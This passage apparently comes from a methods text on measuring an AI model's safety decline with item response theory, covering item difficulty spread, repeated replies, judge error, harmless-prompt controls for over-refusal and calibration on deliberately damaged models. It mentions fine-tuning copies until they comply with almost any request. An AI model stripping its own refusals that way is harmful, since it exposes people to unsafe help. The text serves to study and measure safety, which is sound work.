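Before choosing prompts to track one model from intact to badly damaged, a tester has to decide what range of latent safety levels to cover and the smallest loss to detect. A pilot study can supply the range. The tester fine-tunes a copy of the model until it complies with almost every request, then tries easier and harder prompts until there are some that the intact model handles safely about half the time and some that the damaged copy handles safely about half the time. Suppose this puts the intact model at θ = 5 and the damaged copy at θ = −5, as in the worked example.

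### Where to put 100 items

The test in that example had all 100 items at b = 0. A wider test could use the same number of items, also with a = 1, but space their difficulties 0.1 logits apart from −4.95 to 4.95, so that each logit contains ten. Each item's information is P(1 − P), and adding up such closely spaced items is nearly the same as integrating over difficulty:

test information ≈ 10·[σ(θ + 5) − σ(θ − 5)]

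At θ = 0 this is 10 × (0.993 − 0.007) = 9.87, so the standard error is 1/√9.87, or 0.32 logits. At θ = 5 it is 10 × (1 − 0.5) = 5, for a standard error of 0.45. Integrating the probabilities themselves gives the expected score:

expected score ≈ 10·[ln(1 + e^(θ+5)) − ln(1 + e^(θ−5))]

| Latent level θ | Narrow test: score | Narrow test: standard error | Wide test: score | Wide test: standard error |
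|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 99.3 | 1.23 | 93.1 | 0.45 |
| +4 | 98.2 | 0.75 | 86.9 | 0.37 |
| +3 | 95.3 | 0.47 | 78.7 | 0.34 |
| +2 | 88.1 | 0.31 | 69.5 | 0.32 |
| +1 | 73.1 | 0.23 | 59.8 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 50.0 | 0.20 | 50.0 | 0.32 |

Below 0, the standard errors repeat in reverse order, and each score is 100 minus the score at the matching positive value. Between +3 and −3, the wide test's score falls by 9 to 10 points per logit, so a steady decline looks nearly steady on a chart. The score falls by 6 points in each of the first and last logits.

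The wide test is less precise in the middle of the range. It would need about 250 items to match the narrow test's standard error of 0.20 at θ = 0. The narrow test is the better choice as long as scores on it stay between roughly 11% and 89%.

No choice of item difficulties avoids this trade-off. An item's information, integrated over the whole latent scale, always equals its discrimination a, because ∫a²P(1 − P)dθ = a∫dP = a. A hundred items with a = 1 therefore provide 100 units of information in total, and their difficulties determine only how those units are spread along the scale.

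The same fact gives a rough formula for the size of the test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of d logits at the usual 5% significance level, the loss must be 2.8 times the standard error of the difference between two measurements. That error is √2 times the standard error of one measurement, so the test needs information of about 16/d² at every level:

number of items ≈ 16 × range / (a·d²)

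For a range of ten logits and a = 1, this comes to 160 items to detect a loss of one logit and 640 to detect a loss of half a logit. The ends need extra items because half the information from an item at b = 5 lies above θ = 5. Extending the difficulties to ±7 at the same density raises the 160 items to about 220.

A tester might try to save money by using only very easy and very hard prompts. With 50 items at b = −5 and 50 at b = 5, the standard error is 0.28 at either end but 1.23 at θ = 0. A steady decline would look like two sharp drops with a plateau between them, because the score falls by 19 points from θ = 5 to θ = 3, by only 12 from θ = 3 to θ = −3, and by 19 from θ = −3 to θ = −5.

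Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, prove a stronger result about gaps. Suppose a model changes only on prompts within a band of difficulty that fits inside the largest gap between a benchmark's items. In the worst case, no statistical test can then detect the change more often than it would raise a false alarm, however many replies the tester collects. In the Rasch model, a loss of safety affects every item at least slightly, so a gap only reduces precision. The stronger result matters if the damage is local, for instance if fine-tuning weakens only the refusals of lightly disguised requests.

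They also prove that an even spread of difficulties is the best worst-case choice when nobody knows where on the scale two models differ. Of the 25 benchmarks they examined, in subjects such as mathematics, coding and medicine, 10 were so uneven that their items would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the difficulty range to be evenly spread. But a tester who knows which levels matter, perhaps because a company has promised to stop training at one of them, should put more items at those levels.

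### More replies or more items

Collecting several replies to each item is easier than writing new items. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, calculate what it achieves. With N items and R replies to each, the variance of the score is

variance = (B + W/R)/N

B measures how much the chance of success varies between items, and W is the average of p(1 − p), the randomness of a single reply. Repeating items reduces only W. The researchers had 16 models solve 99 programming problems five times under each of two prompts. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five times or failed all five times, which left little randomness to average out. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most.

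Those figures apply when the 99 problems represent a larger population. If only these 99 matter, B drops out of the calculation and repeats count in full. Treating every reply as a separate problem is wrong in both cases. It gave intervals about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the fixed set.

Tracking one model's decline falls between the two cases. The items stay the same at every checkpoint, so their peculiarities cancel out when checkpoints are compared, as long as fine-tuning doesn't change them. Placing the model on the latent scale is harder, because an item may be easier or harder for this model than its published difficulty implies. Suppose these differences are typically 0.7 logits, roughly what the prediction errors in the check of Dynamic Boundary Evaluation suggest. With items near the model's level, ten replies to each of 100 items give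 a standard error of about 0.09 logits, and one reply to each of 1,000 items gives 0.07. With only 100 items, even unlimited replies would lower the standard error no further than 0.07.

The best number of replies depends on what a new item costs. Zhou and colleagues' formula is

R = √(W/B × cost of an item / cost of a reply)

*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) also shows that one reply per prompt is best when new prompts take no effort to prepare. But each calibrated safety item in Dynamic Boundary Evaluation takes 360 replies to prepare. With the value of W/B from the programming problems, the formula then puts the best number at about 10 replies per item. If the item is used at 20 checkpoints, preparation takes only 18 replies per checkpoint, and the best number falls to about 2. Safety prompts may have a different W/B, particularly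 at high randomness settings, so a tester should estimate it from a pilot with two or three replies per item.

Repeated replies to each prompt are more useful during calibration, when researchers have to estimate the structure of hundreds of items from a few models. Zhang and colleagues simulated replies driven by a single underlying trait. The strongest component in the data explained 24% of the variation with one reply per prompt and 73% with ten, which is partly why they collected ten in their multilingual study.

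### Judges and grades

Testers may gain more from spending money on judging than on repeats. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) analyzed the error in three judges' verdicts on 141 replies to AILuminate prompts. Differences between judges, including disagreements that depended on the reply or on the wording of the judge's instructions, accounted for 73% of the variance of the average score. Variation between repeated verdicts by the same judge on the same reply accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three sets of instructions instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost.

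In a study of decline, a judge that is equally lenient at every checkpoint distorts the results less than these figures suggest. Replacing the judge partway through distorts them more, because the resulting shift in scores looks like a change in the model. A tester should therefore keep every reply and use any new judge to rescore the replies from every checkpoint.

Spreading out the difficulties also limits the effect of judge error. With the judge from the earlier example, the standard error at θ = 5 rises from 0.45 to 0.65 logits on the wide test and triples on the narrow one.

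Grading replies by severity can add information without adding items. The usual extension of item response theory for this, the graded response model, gives each boundary between grades its own difficulty:

chance of grade k or better = σ(a(θ − bₖ))

Suppose an item has three grades (unsafe, partly safe and safe) with boundaries at −2 and +2. Its information is about 0.25 at both θ = −2 and θ = 2, which is as much as a pass-or-fail item has at the one level where it is most informative. But this requires the judge to give the middle grade to 76% of replies from a model at θ = 0. If the judge gives it to only 5% of them, the boundaries almost coincide, and the item's information at θ = 0 is 0.26, compared with 0.25 for a pass-or-fail item. Over a 100-item test, that gain is equivalent to adding about five pass-or-fail items.

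The second case seems closer to current practice. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 grade replies from 1 to 5 and found that it mostly used 1 and 5. Levels from the graded model correlated at 0.95 with those from the Rasch model, so the researchers reduced the grades to safe or unsafe. Grades are also less reliable than this two-way split. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged a sample of the same replies and agreed with GPT-5.2 on safe or unsafe for 94% of them, but on the exact grade for only 87%. Still, grades take almost no effort to record, and in the fine-tuning experiments a harm score separated damaged models whose attack success rates were nearly equal. A tester can keep the grades for the bottom of the range, after checking that the judge uses the middle grades there.

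### Harmless prompts

If a model starts refusing everything, its safety score rises, so the test also needs harmless prompts, scored separately. Wang and colleagues measure over-refusal on its own scale, built from 1,500 plain requests and 52 ways of making a harmless request look suspicious. They didn't simply reverse their jailbreak techniques, because what makes a model comply with a harmful request differs from what makes it refuse a harmless one.

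The harmless prompts also help detect general damage to the model. If its answers to them become incoherent, someone should check by hand how the judge scores its replies to the harmful prompts.

Spreading the items out reduces precision moderately if the harmless set covers a shorter range. Fifty items spread over five logits give a standard error of about 0.34 logits in the middle of the range.

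Harmless prompts can also get into the harmful set by mistake. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate the 315 prompts in MultiJail, and it rated 45 of them harmless or mostly harmless. One of the 45 is a question about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details. Counting a refusal of that prompt as safe raises the safety score of a model that refuses everything.

### Calibrating on damaged models

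Released models fail the easiest items too rarely to give a usable estimate of how difficult those items are. At θ = 3, a model gives an unsafe reply to an item with b = −4 about once in 1,100 tries. If 100 such models each answer the item once, the standard error of its estimated difficulty is 3.3 logits, and usually none of them fails, so there is no data to estimate it from. Adding 40 damaged models, with θ spread evenly from −5 to 3, reduces the standard error to about 0.5.

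The damaged models need to cover the middle of the range as well as the bottom. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 combinations of benchmark data and fitting methods. The methods that can handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few models or when the models' ability levels did not follow a bell curve. A group of undamaged models plus a few badly damaged ones forms two separate clusters, not a bell curve. Copies saved at many points during fine-tuning would fill the gap with little extra work.

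Forty copies of one model are much less informative than 40 unrelated models, because they share the same peculiarities. It would be better to start from several base models and damage them in different ways, by training them on harmful examples, harmless instructions and narrow tasks.

The tester then has to check that the items keep their parameters as models degrade. One way is to estimate each item's difficulty separately from healthy and damaged models, shift the two sets of estimates so their averages match, and look for items whose difficulty still differs by more than the standard errors can explain. This works best for items of medium difficulty, which both groups sometimes fail. If models become more likely to answer drug questions but not weapons questions, a single latent level hides the difference, and the tester should report the two subjects separately.

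Lining up the averages assumes that most items did not change relative to one another. Zhang and colleagues found in simulations of anchor selection that this kind of check becomes unreliable when many items shift in the same direction, which fine-tuning could well cause. If fine-tuning weakened refusals on all but a few subjects, the check might count the general loss as part of the model's overall level and flag the unaffected items as unusual.

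### Replacing items without breaking the series

Test sets need new items as prompts leak into training data and attackers find new techniques. In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026) show how to add them without retesting old models. They fit an item response model to reference models' replies on a first dataset and select some of that dataset's items as anchors. When a new dataset arrives, they estimate its item parameters while holding the anchors' parameters fixed, which puts the new items on the old scale. They then select anchors from the new dataset and repeat the process for each later dataset. A new model only has to answer the anchors.

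They tried this on two collections of ability tests, with about 400 models each. With 100 anchors per dataset, the method predicted full scores to within 2 to 3 percentage points on average, and the error stayed low as the chain of datasets grew. That error is acceptable in the middle of the scale, but near the ceiling 2 points can amount to more than a logit. The experiment also added existing datasets in random order, so it doesn't test what happens when years pass and anchors leak.

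Errors were much larger when the researchers used the items with the highest discrimination as anchors than when they chose anchors to represent all kinds of items. The high-discrimination items covered only a narrow part of the range. On one of the two collections, the method needed roughly 100 reference models to be reliable. For a study of degradation, anchors should therefore cover the whole planned range, and the reference models that answer both old and new items should include damaged ones.

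Each link adds some error. Suppose each anchor's difficulty shifts by 0.4 logits in a random direction from one version of the test to the next. With 20 anchors, the new scale will be off by about 0.09 logits. After four renewals, each linked only to the version before, it will be off by about 0.18. All later measurements share this error, so collecting more replies doesn't reduce it. Evaluators can check for it directly by keeping the original model's weights and running that model on each new version.

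Some movement in the estimated difficulty of individual anchors is normal. When Wang and colleagues left one reference model out of their calibration for harmful requests, 5% of item difficulties moved by more than 0.44 logits, but the estimated level of the omitted model moved by at most 0.03. An anchor is suspect if its difficulty keeps moving in the same direction, especially if it keeps getting easier for newer models.

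To check for leaks, a tester can estimate each new model's level twice, once from the anchors and once from unpublished items. If the anchors give a clearly higher level, the model has probably trained on them or on something similar. With 50 items of each kind spread over ten logits, the tester could detect only gaps of about 1.25 logits or more. Collecting three replies per item lowers that threshold to about 0.7 logits.

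Akhtar and colleagues recommend setting criteria for when to retire or revise a benchmark. For a test of degradation, the reasons to do so should be that an item has leaked or that its difficulty has changed relative to the other items, not that every current model handles it safely.

### Simulating a study before running it

A tester can use the formulas above to simulate a study on paper. Suppose the study measures a model at steps 0 to 10 of fine-tuning, and the model's true θ falls by one logit per step, from 5 to −5. The table compares this steady decline with five alternatives. Each entry gives the difference between the expected results for the steady decline and for an alternative, in standard errors. A significance test at the 5% level would detect a difference of 2.8 standard errors 80% of the time.

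| Alternative to a steady loss | Narrow test | Wide test | Wide test, three replies per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loss during the first two steps | 1.8 | 3.9 | 6.7 |
| One jump from θ = 2 to θ = −2, between steps 5 and 6 | 6.9 | 5.1 | 8.8 |
| Loss slows from 1.2 to 0.8 logits per step at step 5 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| Loss slows from 1.1 to 0.9 logits per step at step 5 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| No loss during the last two steps | 1.8 | 3.9 | 6.7 |

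For the first and last rows, the calculation compares the scores at the start and end of the period. For the jump, it compares the score at step 5 with the average score at steps 3 and 7. For the two slowdowns, it fits a line that can bend at step 5 and gives more weight to the more precise measurements.

The narrow test is better for identifying the jump, because the jump happens where that test is most precise. But it can't reliably show whether safety fell during the first two steps or had stopped falling by the end. The wide test can, although neither test would reliably detect the slight slowdown in the fourth row. Even with three replies per item, the wide test would miss that slowdown about 30% of the time.

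These figures assume a perfect judge and exactly known item parameters. With the example judge, the 3.9 in the first row drops to 2.8 and the 1.8 to 1.0. Real errors may be even larger. In two applications that Messing studied, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so the correct ones were two to three times as large. If that were true of this study, the wide test would no longer give a clear result for the first row either. The errors should be smaller in a comparison between checkpoints, since a stable judge's errors partly cancel, but measuring how much smaller would require a pilot with several judges.

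Saving the weights often helps the tester distinguish a sudden drop in safety from a steep but gradual one. To limit the number of test runs, the tester can first test every tenth saved copy, then test the copies around any large drop.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest using short tests to measure more checkpoints. But *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) found that, in ten training runs, scores estimated from 100 items with an item response model gave visibly noisier curves that rose less steadily. Hofmann and colleagues later got smoother curves by plotting the latent level and choosing questions adaptively, so the outcome seems to depend on the details of the method. Running the short test alongside the full one at a few checkpoints would show whether it is good enough.

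### What to report

A report on the study should give counts as well as percentages: the number of items, the replies per item, the unsafe replies at each checkpoint, and the number of items on which every reply was safe or every reply was unsafe. Readers can then work out the uncertainty near the limits.

It should also show the test's information, or its standard error, at every latent level, so readers can see where the test could have detected a change. If the tester requires a standard error of at most 0.5 logits, the wide test's informative range runs from about −5.4 to 5.4, and the narrow test's from −3.1 to 3.1.

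A score at the test's floor or ceiling should be reported as a bound. A perfect score on the wide test means that the model's level is at least 6.1, at 95% confidence, compared with at least 3.5 for a perfect score on the narrow test. If a later checkpoint has an estimated level of 2.0, with an upper limit of 2.6, the analyst can cautiously report a loss of at least 3.5 logits (6.1 minus 2.6), but shouldn't replace the perfect score with an arbitrary value to calculate an exact loss. When fitting a curve to the whole series, the analyst can treat a perfect score as "at least this high", as a Tobit model does.

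Testers who describe the shape of the decline should name the scale and cover only the checkpoints inside the informative range. For example, a tester who used the narrow test in the simulated study could report that the model lost about one logit per step from step 2 to step 8. For earlier and later steps, the tester should give bounds on the model's level and leave open whether the decline was faster, slower or absent.
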